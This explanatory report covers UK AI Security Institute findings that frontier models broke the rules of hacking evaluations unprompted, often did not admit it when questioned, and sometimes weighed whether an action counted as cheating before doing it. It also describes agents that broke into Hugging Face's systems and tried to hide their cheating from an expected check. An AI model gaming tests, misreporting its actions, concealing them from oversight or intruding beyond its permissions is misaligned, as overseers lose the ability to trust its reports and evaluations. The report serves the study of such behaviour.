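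The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, which ask a model to find a hidden string in a simulated system and set rules for how it may do so. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to break those rules without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%.

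Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI infers that the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its model. The rates are lower bounds because the language model that searched the records may have missed some attempts.

When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not reliably mention the cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss it either, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Models that didn't admit to cheating may have been concealing it, but AISI points out that some may have sincerely believed the action was allowed. Asking a model about the rules before and after the task could help separate misunderstanding from denial.

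In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems tried to hide their cheating from a check that, according to investigators, did not exist. They were responding to oversight they expected, so a developer can't predict whether agents will hide misbehavior just from knowing which detectors are in use.

None of these cases shows that past penalties caused a model to hide anything. The o3 versions had no safety training, AISI did not compare models trained with and without penalties, and agents can expect a check for many reasons, including what they learned from ordinary text. To show the cause, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with the penalty in only one run, and compare the results using detectors that neither run had trained against.
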